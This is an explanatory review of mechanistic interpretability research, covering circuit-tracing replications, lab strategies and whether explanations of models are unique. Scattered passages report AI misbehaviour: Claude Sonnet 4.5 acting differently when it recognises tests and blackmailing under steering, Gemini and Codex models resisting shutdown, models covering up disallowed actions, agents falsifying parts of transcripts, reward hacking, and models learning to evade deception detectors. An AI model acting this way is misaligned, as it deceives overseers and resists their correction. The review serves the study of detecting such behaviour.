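In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) assigned topics to 80,814 papers from the main programmes of five leading AI conferences. They found 13 papers on mechanistic interpretability in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025, which was still only about 0.5% of that year's papers. Because they took topics from titles and authors' keywords, they may have missed relevant papers that don't use the phrase. They also left out workshops and company websites, where much of the work described here first appeared.

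Counts of interpretability papers vary widely with the method. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a search for "mechanistic interpretability" in Web of Science, a large database of academic publications, found only 24 papers. Other searches were too broad and returned mostly medical research, such as a study that combined machine learning with a mechanistic model of brain tumours. *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*, part of a 2025 review of AI safety research, lists 33 papers under reverse engineering and another 11 on detecting lies and deception.

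The best comparison of companies with universities covers generative AI as a whole, so its figures may not hold for interpretability. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, counted papers from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies and six American universities. They split the credit for each paper among its authors, so a company with two of four authors got half a paper. On this basis, the companies produced 30% of the papers but received 60% of the citations.

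Strauss and colleagues also found that OpenAlex, the open database they started from, contained no papers from Anthropic. This gap would affect any count by affiliation, so they collected the papers from the company's website. They left out system cards, but a count without these would miss some of the most relevant evidence about production models, such as Anthropic's experiment on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaves well because it recognises tests.

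Counts of research by model are also incomplete. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) reviews research on how language models represent syntax. BERT, a Google model from 2018, accounts for 30% of the results in the review's database, and four models account for 62%. The review isn't limited to mechanistic work, and older research on BERT makes up much of the literature on syntax. The NDIF researchers' survey of 184 interpretability papers is more relevant, but it records how capable the models were, not whether companies were serving them to users.

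Of the ten papers in the audit, only one, Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet, concerns a production model. The auditors chose the papers to cover different methods of making causal claims, so we can't reliably estimate from them what share of the field's papers study production models.

### Circuit tracing, from Claude to Gemma

Anthropic published its two circuit-tracing papers on the Transformer Circuits Thread on 27 March 2025. Every author worked at Anthropic. The papers explain how to train the transcoders, build the graphs and test them, in enough detail for others to write their own versions. Anthropic did not release the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku or the 18-layer research model, or the transcoders it had trained on them.

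Two months later, on 29 May, Anthropic released an open-source library that applies the method to open-weight models. The release combined work from three organisations. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) credits the library to Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, members of the company's Fellows programme, who were mentored by Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey from the original team. Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, built the web interface. The library worked with Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, and its Gemma graphs used transcoders from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope project.

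*Circuit-Tracer*, by Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, describes a single library for finding, displaying, annotating and intervening on circuits. The paper appeared at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on the analysis of language models, so the open version of the method went through academic review. The library's first release used separate transcoders for each layer, and support for the cross-layer transcoders used in the original papers came later.

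Other groups wrote their own code. EleutherAI released a library called Attribute, and Goodfire built an internal version and tried it on GPT-2. Researchers from EleutherAI, Goodfire, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Decode Research published their results together in *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, which Lin (2025) announced on 6 August in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*.

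The report's 18 authors include Lindsey and Ameisen, who helped invent the method and mentored the developers of the first open library. Involving them was a sensible way to get the details right, but it means the five organisations on the title page don't count as five independent replications. The separate implementations by EleutherAI and Goodfire are better evidence that the method doesn't depend on a quirk of Anthropic's code.

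### What the open versions reproduced

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues write in the landscape report that the replications reproduced many of the original findings. The clearest case is a question that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In Gemma-2-2B, the "Texas" features became active before the features that push the model to say "Austin". Gemma's graph also contained direct links from Dallas to Austin, as Claude's had.

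The open work also supported Anthropic's choice of cross-layer transcoders over separate ones for each layer. The cross-layer kind generally achieved higher replacement scores on GPT-2, tested with 260 selected prompts, meaning that more of the influence on the output could be traced through features. The result was similar on Llama 3.2 1B. The simpler per-layer transcoders were not dramatically worse, though, which is useful for groups without the resources to train cross-layer ones.

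Another experiment shows that one measure of success can improve while another gets worse. The researchers gave a GPT-2 transcoder further training to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original model's. KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, fell from 0.33 to 0.20, so the predictions did get closer. But the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705, meaning that slightly less of the computation could be traced through the replacement model's features.

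### What came out differently

The mechanisms in small models were often "less exciting" than those in Haiku, which may be because the small models are less capable. Llama-3.2-1B, for instance, has features that track where clauses end, which help it interpret fragments such as "Because the suspect changed the file". When predicting a rhyme for "bent", models appeared to combine features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and even "-es" with features for the rhyme itself. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models actually combine such rough rules or whether the transcoder had split one feature into several.

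Goodfire's test on GPT-2 raised more doubts about the method, because the results could be compared with earlier research on the same behaviour. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should continue with a number above 11. The graph contained some sensible features, including one that promotes larger numbers when the first year ends in a number close to 11. It also contained one that promotes even numbers after odd ones, which seems useless here. Overall, the features responded to much narrower sets of inputs than the earlier account of the circuit would suggest. The report attributes this to transcoder training, which rewards sparse descriptions.

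A similar problem with addition affects how we should read the results on Claude. Other researchers have evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using a kind of trigonometry. Attribution graphs for addition don't seem to recover that structure. They show something more like a lookup table, with features for particular combinations of inputs. Lindsey and colleagues say that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure because they are trained to preserve information but not its shape.

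Haiku's feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 is this kind of lookup feature. It might be a real part of how Haiku adds, or a fragment of a smoother mechanism that the transcoder split up. Anthropic's interventions show that the feature affects the answer, but that would be true under either explanation. Telling them apart would require looking for the helix in Haiku's activations, which only Anthropic can do.

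Many of the open graphs also had so many error terms that researchers couldn't follow the important circuits, and nobody had yet reproduced the newer work on attention in open models. OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, has since taken its own approach, which according to Neuronpedia replaces both attention and the MLPs with readable parts. The site can now generate such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, including one for Dallas and Austin.

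### What nobody can test without Claude

As long as Anthropic serves Claude 3.5 Haiku, outsiders can run the published prompts on it and check that it answers "Austin", or that its explanation of how it added two numbers includes carrying the 1. But they can't check the graph behind either answer or repeat the rhyming experiments.

Outsiders can't check Anthropic's informal estimate of how often the method gives a satisfying account of Claude's answers. A good independent test would draw prompts at random from ordinary use, set a standard for success beforehand, and publish the failures. Anyone could already run this test on Gemma, but the resulting success rate wouldn't verify the estimate for Claude.

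Trott (2025) points out in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that the field has no agreed way to decide how much the Gemma result should raise our confidence in the Claude one. Two models might share a mechanism in several senses. Parts of each might do the same job, sit at a similar depth, connect to other parts in the same way, or form at the same stage of training. Evidence for one of these similarities is not necessarily evidence for another.

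Trott tested this on one of the easiest cases, attention heads that attend to the previous token. He compared nine training runs with different random starting values at each of four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The heads emerged at very similar times, after roughly 2 billion tokens of training, but their positions in the network varied much more. If near-identical small models can differ in this way, a circuit in Gemma is weak evidence about the details of one in Claude. The replication is reasonable evidence that language models can look up a fact in two steps and that circuit tracing can detect this, but the claim that Haiku does so still rests on Anthropic's own experiments.

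### What each side contributes

Company teams supply nearly all the results on closed production models because they have the weights. For example, OpenAI found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o. Outsiders could fine-tune GPT-4o through OpenAI's service and observe broad misbehaviour, but they couldn't look inside the model for the cause.

Open groups supply much of the testing, including benchmarks such as MIB and *AxBench*, and negative results such as Paulo and Belrose's finding that dictionaries change from one training run to the next. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) evaluates interpretability research by running it, rather than judging only the written account. Its replication tasks include the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small and the small network that learned modular addition. These tasks are possible because the models are available to everyone.

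Google DeepMind is an exception to this pattern. Although it is a frontier developer, it published some of the best-known evidence against sparse autoencoders, a method in which it had invested heavily. It did the work on a Gemma 2 model, so outsiders could in principle repeat it. Open groups also introduce methods of their own, as well as testing other people's ideas. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, which appeared at ICML in 2026, introduced a way to trace circuits without the learned dictionaries that company teams had done much to develop.

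We should still expect gaps in what companies publish. If a company tried a method on its best model and it failed, outsiders usually couldn't find out. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that public AI research declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, and cite reporting that the company may be holding work back for competitive reasons. Their figures don't separate out interpretability.

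### The same people on both sides

Strauss and colleagues found little co-authorship between the companies and universities they studied. In interpretability, however, company and academic researchers often work together to set out the field's unsolved problems. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Sharkey and colleagues, has 29 authors, whose affiliations include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI, MIT, Harvard and Northeastern University. None is listed at OpenAI. Four of them (Joshua Batson, Jack Lindsey, Neel Nanda and Tom McGrath) also worked on the August 2025 landscape report.

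Researchers also move between organisations. Callum McDougall was an author of Anthropic's March 2025 circuit-tracing paper and, by December, the first author of Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2*. Curt Tigges was science lead at Decode Research when the open library came out, and was later first author of Goodfire's paper on neurons. They take with them practical knowledge that never appears in a methods section, though presumably not weights or unpublished results.

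Fellowships make it even harder to separate company research from outside research. The University of Amsterdam lists *Circuit-Tracer* among its publications because Hanna belonged to its Institute for Logic, Language and Computation, while Anthropic presents the library as a project led by its Fellows. Two of the four authors were Anthropic staff, so the fractional method would give the company half the credit for the paper if we count Fellows as outsiders, and all of it if we don't.

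MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, has helped build open interpretability research. According to MATS, a scholar from its summer 2024 cohort co-founded Decode Research, whose website now hosts tools from Anthropic's Fellows, Google DeepMind and university groups. The next winter, MATS supported about 80 fellows but reduced the share working on interpretability to make room for evaluations, oversight and control.

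## Is complete reverse-engineering still the aim?

The Google DeepMind and Anthropic teams once aimed to work out a language model's whole mechanism, but both now give priority to narrower safety problems. Leo Gao at OpenAI and researchers at Goodfire still defend the larger aim.

Complete reverse-engineering was Anthropic's aim in 2023. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) described the company's research as a foundation for the field and superposition as the first problem to solve. The blog post *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes enthusiasm that year, followed by confusion in 2024 and 2025, when features turned out to be vaguer than their labels suggested and simpler methods worked as well or better on practical tasks.

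### Google DeepMind's reasons

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (1 December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's team had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering. They imagine a critic asking whether this means giving up, and answer, "In a strictly technical sense yes". They had wanted a full account of models mainly to help make artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) turn out well, and they now think a full account isn't necessary for that.

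They were disappointed with the field's progress, including their own. Dictionaries leave an approximation error that shows no sign of going away. Models often compensate when researchers disable a part, so the results of interventions are hard to interpret. Long runs with tools and random sampling make the computation more complicated, and models designed to be readable show no sign of becoming cheap enough to use at the frontier. They picture a network with some legible structure, where the successes so far have come from, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also matter for performance but that researchers have hardly studied.

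The team also thinks it measured progress badly. It spent much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders (SAEs) reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. The error fell, but nobody knew how low it had to be, or how a lower error related to what an SAE could do. The team learned more from practical tests, such as the one in which SAE-based detectors performed worse than plain probes on unfamiliar prompts.

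Each project now needs a "North Star", a problem whose solution would help prepare for AGI, and a *proxy task*, a measurable task on today's models that tracks progress towards it. For example, the North Star might be to stop future models from behaving differently when tested, and the proxy task might be to suppress that behaviour in a current model. The approach's main example is Anthropic's experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which raised measured misbehaviour from 0% to 8%. The experiment used a steering vector made from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better, despite the effort the field had put into them.

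A proxy task can also test an explanation. In one project that the team supervised, researchers compared a reasoning model with the base model it came from. The two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the model backtracks to reconsider. The researchers guessed that the base model could already backtrack but was bad at doing so at the right time. They generated the text with the base model and used the reasoning model only to trigger backtracking, which recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. This gave a useful account of what training had changed without describing a circuit.

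### Anthropic, a year later

On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's team had historically worked towards fully understanding neural networks by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the previous year, the team had moved towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Nanda and colleagues stress disappointing results, while Lindsey starts with why interpretability is needed. Safety researchers need to understand misbehaviour and catch it during training and use, even as newer models write down less of their reasoning. Claude and other models have also aimed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and someone has to find the causes and explain them to the public. Lindsey's team has put significant effort into such investigations, including one into an incident during the UK AI Security Institute's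 cyber tests.

Anthropic's change seems less sweeping than Google DeepMind's, because the team is keeping a programme of basic science on how models think and generalise. Lindsey's group of five was also working in much this way in 2025, when Nanda and colleagues praised it. They report that he finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help during the research. They think his group can reasonably follow its curiosity because it is among the first to look inside each new Claude model, where there is usually something to find.

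### Those who still want the whole mechanism

Four days after Google DeepMind's announcement, Gao (2025) argued the opposite in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers, but says the post is his personal opinion and may not represent his team.

Gao compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing out values. Each printout gives a small and possibly misleading clue, whereas a proper debugger quickly reveals assumptions the programmer didn't know they were making. He also expects AGI to look very different from current models, and researchers can't tell when a safety method will stop working if they don't know why it works.

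Gao's intermediate goal is an "interpretable GPT-1", a readable version of OpenAI's 2018 language model, which has about 117 million parameters. He expects that studying it would teach researchers how to build a readable GPT-2, even if the weight-sparse method never reaches frontier models.

As evidence of progress, Gao compares the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small with circuits in his team's weight-sparse models. The GPT-2 circuit has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in all. In the weight-sparse models, his team explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person can often understand the result in a day. The comparison overstates the new method's advantage because the weight-sparse models were trained to be readable, and Gao acknowledges that this makes the two harder to compare.

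Gao acknowledges that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests he and his colleagues can devise, so researchers have to use weaker ones. He sees this as healthy, because the field won't run out of ways to measure improvement. Even so, GPT-1 is a distant target. AlgZoo, a collection of test models released in January 2026, was described as "uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters", and GPT-1 has nearly 80,000 times as many.

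Goodfire wants to build frontier systems that people can understand, which goes further than inspecting existing ones. In *on optimism for interpretability*, Goodfire accepts that the tools have to be ready before developers widely deploy superintelligent models. Cammarata's essay on readable neurons made some outsiders more optimistic about this plan. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Some researchers, including Gao, were less enthusiastic, so people who share the ambition don't necessarily agree on how to achieve it.

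It is harder to tell whether university programmes still aim for complete reverse-engineering. Sharkey and colleagues, several of whom work at universities, treat decomposition as a central step, but their definition of understanding also covers practical control. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), from the University of Oxford, considers letting users, such as a doctor making a diagnosis with the help of an AI system, query and edit a model in ordinary language, because neurons and SAE features are often hard to use. The agenda still calls for deeper mechanistic checks on models' explanations of their own reasoning.

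A reader of Gao's post proposed a more traditional plan, in which a laboratory would fully understand one-layer models before moving on to two layers and then four. Nanda and colleagues would want an unusually convincing justification for such a project, because they think very small models have quirks that won't carry over to frontier models.

### What would count as failure?

| Programme | Next goal | What would count as failure |
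|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind; Nanda and colleagues | solve proxy tasks on current models, such as finding a hidden goal | for one exploratory project: no task that validates its findings after about two weeks and at most one extension |
| Anthropic; Lindsey | help safety work within 6 to 18 months | by implication, no practical use after 18 months |
| Gao | an interpretable GPT-1 | no stated condition, though scores on stricter tests would show a lack of progress |
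| Goodfire | tools for building understandable frontier systems | by implication, widespread superintelligent models before the tools are ready |

Google DeepMind has the clearest rule, but it applies only to single projects, and Nanda and colleagues don't say what would persuade them that the whole strategy was wrong. A reasonable complaint about Gao's programme is that it could go on for many years without anyone being able to show that it had failed.

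Short deadlines also have a drawback. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin predicting how their theories would change the world before inventing them. Nanda and colleagues concede that their approach may sacrifice some breakthroughs, and that members of their team disagree about how much curiosity-driven work to do. But they think researchers already do too much curiosity-driven work because they enjoy it, so the next person to join the field should probably favour the pragmatic approach.

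### Can a person hold the explanation?

In their 2025 article *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue that large models are complex systems, like brains or the weather, and that an explanation short enough for a person to grasp may have to leave out too much of what determines their behaviour. If a model's weights fill a terabyte and a long book takes up a megabyte, a book-length explanation would have to compress the model a million times. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather start from high-level patterns in a model's representations and work down. Hendrycks called Google DeepMind's change of course "entirely foreseeable".

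The million-to-one ratio makes the task look harder than it is. Much of a model's size probably comes from storing facts, and a person can understand how a database works without memorising its contents.

A commenter on Gao's post replied that even a person who answers one question about the model at a time, and can look up whatever is relevant, would have to consider all the detail again. To be certain of an answer, they would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it. The backup heads in GPT-2 Small are an example, since they do little until something disables the main ones. The commenter also asked why Gao calls the programme ambitious if he would settle for answers that are merely more reliable than today's. The comment seems a strong argument against ever claiming to understand a large model completely, but it is a weaker argument against trying to understand much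 more than we do.

Nanda's objection is about reliability. In the July 2025 interview with Wiblin, he said people shouldn't expect any field of safety research to make them certain a model isn't deceptive. As Wiblin put it, if researchers understood 90% of a model, the deception could be in the other 10%.

Nanda also warned that several explanations can fit the same result. Meng, Bau and colleagues had edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get there, the model gave train directions to Rome, as if the edit had replaced the old fact. But when a prompt says "I love the Eiffel Tower" and then asks where Barack Obama was born, a model edited in this way may also answer Rome. The edit had apparently added a much stronger new fact that overrode the old one without replacing it. Nanda still thinks that detecting deception with medium reliability would be extremely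 valuable. According to the programme's summary, his view of the field has moved from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal".

Defenders of the ambitious aim reply that partial understanding makes further understanding easier. Gao hopes to get from GPT-1 to GPT-2 this way, and Cammarata expects each neuron researchers understand to help them understand its neighbours. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay from Stanford, lists cases where understanding has already proved useful. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new way of analysing image networks to find a record-setting classifier, and the discovery of attention heads that copy repeated patterns later led to better alternatives to the transformer. These cases show that incomplete knowledge can be useful, which Nanda would accept, but not that it adds up to a complete account.

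The better reply is that mechanisms support predictions about cases nobody has tested. For example, the indirect-object circuit correctly implied that mentioning "Mary" twice would lead GPT-2 Small to make more mistakes. Without a mechanism, a finding about one model may not hold for another. When Google DeepMind investigated Gemini's resistance to shutdown, clearer instructions ended it, but Palisade Research later found that some Codex models, which specialise in coding, occasionally resisted even with clearer instructions. Nanda and colleagues could only speculate about the reason because those models are closed.

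A mechanism found in Gemini might not have carried over to Codex either, but it would have given researchers with access something specific to look for. None of this requires a complete account, which matters most for claims of absence, such as the claim that a model has no hidden goal.

### When a proxy task stops tracking the goal

Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that proxy tasks are subject to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people optimise for it. They give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of admissions but miss strategic deception.

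Suppose the detector catches 95% of lies that a model admits to in its reasoning and 10% of the rest. If models admit to 90% of the lies in the benchmark, the detector catches 86.5% overall. If a newer model admits to only 20% of its lies, the detector catches 27%. The benchmark score would still be 86.5%, so researchers relying on it would not notice the drop. This is a current concern because newer models do write down less of their reasoning.

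Nanda and colleagues recommend regularly looking for ways a proxy could diverge from the real goal, and replacing it when it does. They don't explain how a team would notice the divergence in time, and a team whose results depend on the proxy has a reason not to look hard for divergence.

This problem could have affected even the case that Nanda and colleagues hold up as an example. With several steering vectors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped mentioning that it was being tested but didn't blackmail anyone, while another vector did lead to blackmail. Researchers who picked vectors by how much misbehaviour they revealed might choose one that caused the misbehaviour instead of uncovering it. Nanda and colleagues doubt that this happened here but say researchers need to check for it.

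A related worry is that if developers train a model against a detector's readings, the model may learn to hide what the detector looks for. Another commenter on Gao's post thinks that this limits how useful pragmatic tools can become, and that a deeper understanding might be harder to evade. Nobody has tested whether a deeper understanding would help in this way on a frontier model, because no complete or nearly complete account of one exists.

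The Effective Altruism Forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* goes further and argues that chasing metrics will crowd out understanding altogether. It cites the natural language autoencoder as an example, saying it fails both as an explanation and as a practical tool. The second criticism is too harsh, since Anthropic's researchers used the autoencoder to find the mismatched training examples behind Claude's language switches.

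### Amodei's goal for 2027

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei set Anthropic the goal of being able to reliably detect most problems in a model through interpretability by 2027. A team could meet this goal without reverse-engineering a whole model, so Anthropic's new priorities are compatible with it and may serve it better than the old ones did.

No published result shows that Anthropic had met the goal by December 2026. Its tools have helped to explain particular problems, often after researchers had noticed odd behaviour by other means. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that detect it in real time. That result is promising for one known problem, but it is much harder to establish whether a tool catches most problems, because nobody has a full list of what is wrong with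 any frontier model.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 also suggests that practice lags behind the research. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), a personal blog post about the official reports, notes that the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" never appear in the 91 pages from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, or in OpenAI's 51 pages. METR and Redwood Research worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, and METR judged that the agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of those it evaluated. METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either.

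A word search can't prove that nobody at OpenAI examined the model's activations, and the incident didn't test Anthropic's tools. But incidents like this are where a reliable detector would be most useful.

If "by 2027" means the start of the year, Anthropic will almost certainly miss the goal. If it means the end, the company has about another year and would need to publish detection rates on problems its auditors didn't know about in advance.

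### Is this a split between companies and universities?

Researchers in both company and open programmes disagree about whether to aim for complete reverse-engineering. Google DeepMind's team is divided over basic science, Gao doesn't speak for all his colleagues at OpenAI, and Goodfire builds practical monitors while pursuing a much larger ambition. Outside the frontier developers, Stephen Casper of MIT and Jacob Steinhardt argued for something like the pragmatic approach before Google DeepMind adopted it. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge this, and deny that they changed course to prove their worth to Google.

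*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff work on pragmatic interpretability. If the field had about 200 people, as Nanda suggested in July 2025, this would be 15% to 30% of it, though that compares full-time equivalents with a headcount. The categories are also loose, since the review lists both Amodei and Lee Sharkey, the first author of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, among the names associated with the pragmatic approach.

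Companies have more opportunity and more reason than academics to be pragmatic. Only their own staff can examine a closed model after an incident, and their customers and regulators want to know what happened. Nanda and colleagues encourage academics to apply the same simple methods to open-weight models. But researchers outside the companies give up less by choosing the ambitious aim, because the next target for that work is a model the size of GPT-1, which many university groups could afford to train.

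## How should a claim of full understanding be judged?

An explanation of a model can pass every test its authors ran even when many other explanations would pass too. It can also correctly describe something the model never learned. Experiments published since 2025 show both problems, in networks of a few neurons and in real language models. Anyone judging a claim that a model is 90% or 100% understood therefore needs to know what the percentage measures and what score a wrong explanation would have got.

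### Many circuits for one behaviour

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, started with a network small enough that they could test every candidate explanation instead of stopping at the first good one. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They used both of the usual approaches, which are to find a circuit and then interpret it, and to choose an algorithm and then look for where the network carries it out.

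Neither direction led to a single answer. Many different parts of the network computed XOR perfectly on their own, and each could be interpreted as several different sets of logic gates. In the other direction, the researchers tried only two algorithms, and the network matched both. Whenever they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm and the corresponding activations in the network, the two outputs agreed. Each algorithm also matched the network in more than one place.

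Some of this freedom comes from deciding what an activation means. Suppose a neuron has two inputs and its activation equals the number that are true, so it can be 0, 1 or 2. The neuron is an OR gate if "on" means above 0.5, and an AND gate if "on" means above 1.5. The rest of the network rules out some of these readings, but in these experiments more than one remained.

Findings from a six-neuron network may not apply to language models. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in GPT-2, using the indirect-object task. Their method learns which of the model's roughly 32,500 connections to keep and sets the rest to zero. After finding a circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

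The search produced two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both ranked the correct name higher on every test sentence. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of those used by either circuit. Twenty searches gave circuits that were right 99.6% of the time on average, but only 11 connections appeared in all twenty. Without the penalty, and with only the random starting values changed, there were still only 20 connections that appeared in every circuit.

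The researchers also found a circuit with only three connections, which run from the input through the first MLP and one late attention head to the output. The circuit alone was right 86.7% of the time. Removing any one of the three connections from the full model left the model's accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. This is puzzling because the connections form a chain, so removing one should already break it.

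Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has many mechanisms for the task, all active in normal use. They have better evidence that the mechanisms exist than that all of them are normally active. When they kept everything except the first circuit, the model did no better than chance, although what was left included 93% of the second circuit's connections. So either the 96 shared connections matter a lot, or the rest of the model stops the second circuit from doing what it can do alone. A search over 32,500 on-off switches might also assemble a circuit that the model doesn't normally use.

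The task was easy too, since a circuit only had to rank one name above another. The researchers then tried a different search method with two goals. The overlap between circuits from different random starts fell as low as 6% when a circuit only had to pick the right name, and as low as 34% when it had to match the model's probabilities for every word. Stricter requirements therefore seem to leave fewer explanations that fit, though still more than one.

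### Neurons that pass the usual checks

In Cammarata's essay on readable neurons, Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". When the researchers remove 18 "Lion King" neurons, it answers "Simba", the character one step earlier in the reasoning. The probability of "Scar" falls to 24%, whereas removing 18 random neurons from the same layers leaves it at 91%. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, accepts this as a real causal experiment and asks how many of the neurons were needed.

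Yavuz used similar two-step questions on three much smaller models, with 1 to 2 billion parameters, and didn't test those 18 neurons. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step, such as who the main character of *The Lion King* is. This made the model prefer the first-step answer in 28 of 32 cases. Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

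Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. On the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough to change the answer in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This happened in 4 of the 13 cases where the model had been confident and 13 of the 15 where it had been less confident, but Yavuz chose the cutoff between the two groups after seeing some of the results.

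A simpler experiment in the same paper is more worrying. Yavuz picked 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that mattered for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The neurons' effects added up neatly, and the same neurons also mattered for ten new questions. By the usual standards, this looks like a small circuit for capitals.

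Then Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, and almost nothing changed. The neurons had nearly the same activations whatever the country. The model needed the constant signal they supplied, but there was no evidence that they carried any information about Paris. Swapping in activations from another question can reveal this, which a control with random neurons can't do.

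### Features in a network that has learned nothing

Feature labels have a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same average size and spread. The copies contained no learned computation for an autoencoder to find.

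A 70-billion-parameter Llama model labelled 100 features per autoencoder, then used each label to judge which marked tokens activated the feature. For the largest Pythia model, the scores from the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores were close to chance in a control where a word got a new random vector each time it appeared, so the judge wasn't simply approving everything.

The labels from the random networks could have been correct. A random network still turns the same word into a similar vector each time, so an autoencoder can find a direction for that word and a language model can label it correctly. Such a label describes the text, not what the network learned in training. Features in the random networks mostly responded to one or a few distinct tokens. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range, as one would expect if they represented more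 abstract things, but the standard scores don't measure that difference.

Heap and colleagues found a clearer gap between trained and random networks in the smaller models, and an earlier Anthropic study found that label scores could distinguish trained from random one-layer models. The result also doesn't undermine the steering experiments on Claude, because a random network has no sensible behaviour to steer. But it does mean that good labels for most features are weak evidence about learned computation until someone reports the score for a randomised copy of the network. Heap and colleagues recommend making that comparison routine.

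### Can several explanations be right?

Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations of the same behaviour at the same level of detail, and found competing explanations that differ on which algorithm the network runs, or where. What philosophers of science call explanatory pluralism doesn't quite resolve this conflict. It allows a system to have several correct descriptions at different levels, as when a sorting program is described both as an algorithm and as voltages in a chip.

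They also discuss a more pragmatic reply: accept any explanation that lets people predict or control the network. Chen and colleagues take a related view of their own circuits, which they still regard as meaningful, but as some of many valid versions, so a researcher should claim to have found one possible mechanism rather than the only one.

That is reasonable if the aim is to steer one behaviour. It is less reassuring for a claim of full understanding, because two explanations that make the same predictions on every tested input may make different ones elsewhere. XOR has only four inputs, so two correct formulas always give the same output, but a language model has practically unlimited inputs. If one circuit for the indirect-object task relies on word order and another on repetition, they will probably predict different outputs for some sentence, and researchers could look for that sentence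 and see which circuit the model follows. If nobody has looked, we don't know whether the explanations are equivalent or one of them is wrong.

### Ninety per cent of the neurons

Even a correct account of most parts may explain few answers. Suppose researchers understand 90% of a model's neurons, a figure close to the one from the audit of Qwen3-32B, and that a particular answer depends on 50 neurons. If each neuron's chance of being understood is independent of the others', the chance that all 50 are understood is

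0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005, or about 0.5%

On average, five of the 50 neurons would be unexplained. Understanding 97% of the model's neurons would raise the chance of understanding all 50 to 22%. For a 90% chance, researchers would need to understand 99.8% of the model's neurons.

Assuming independence can make the estimated share of fully explained answers too low or too high. The neurons that nobody understands may be concentrated in certain layers or subjects. In the extreme case, each answer depends either entirely on understood neurons or entirely on unexplained ones, and researchers who understand 90% of neurons could fully explain 90% of answers. But the unexplained neurons could also be spread so evenly that every answer depends on exactly five of them, and the same researchers could then fully explain none.

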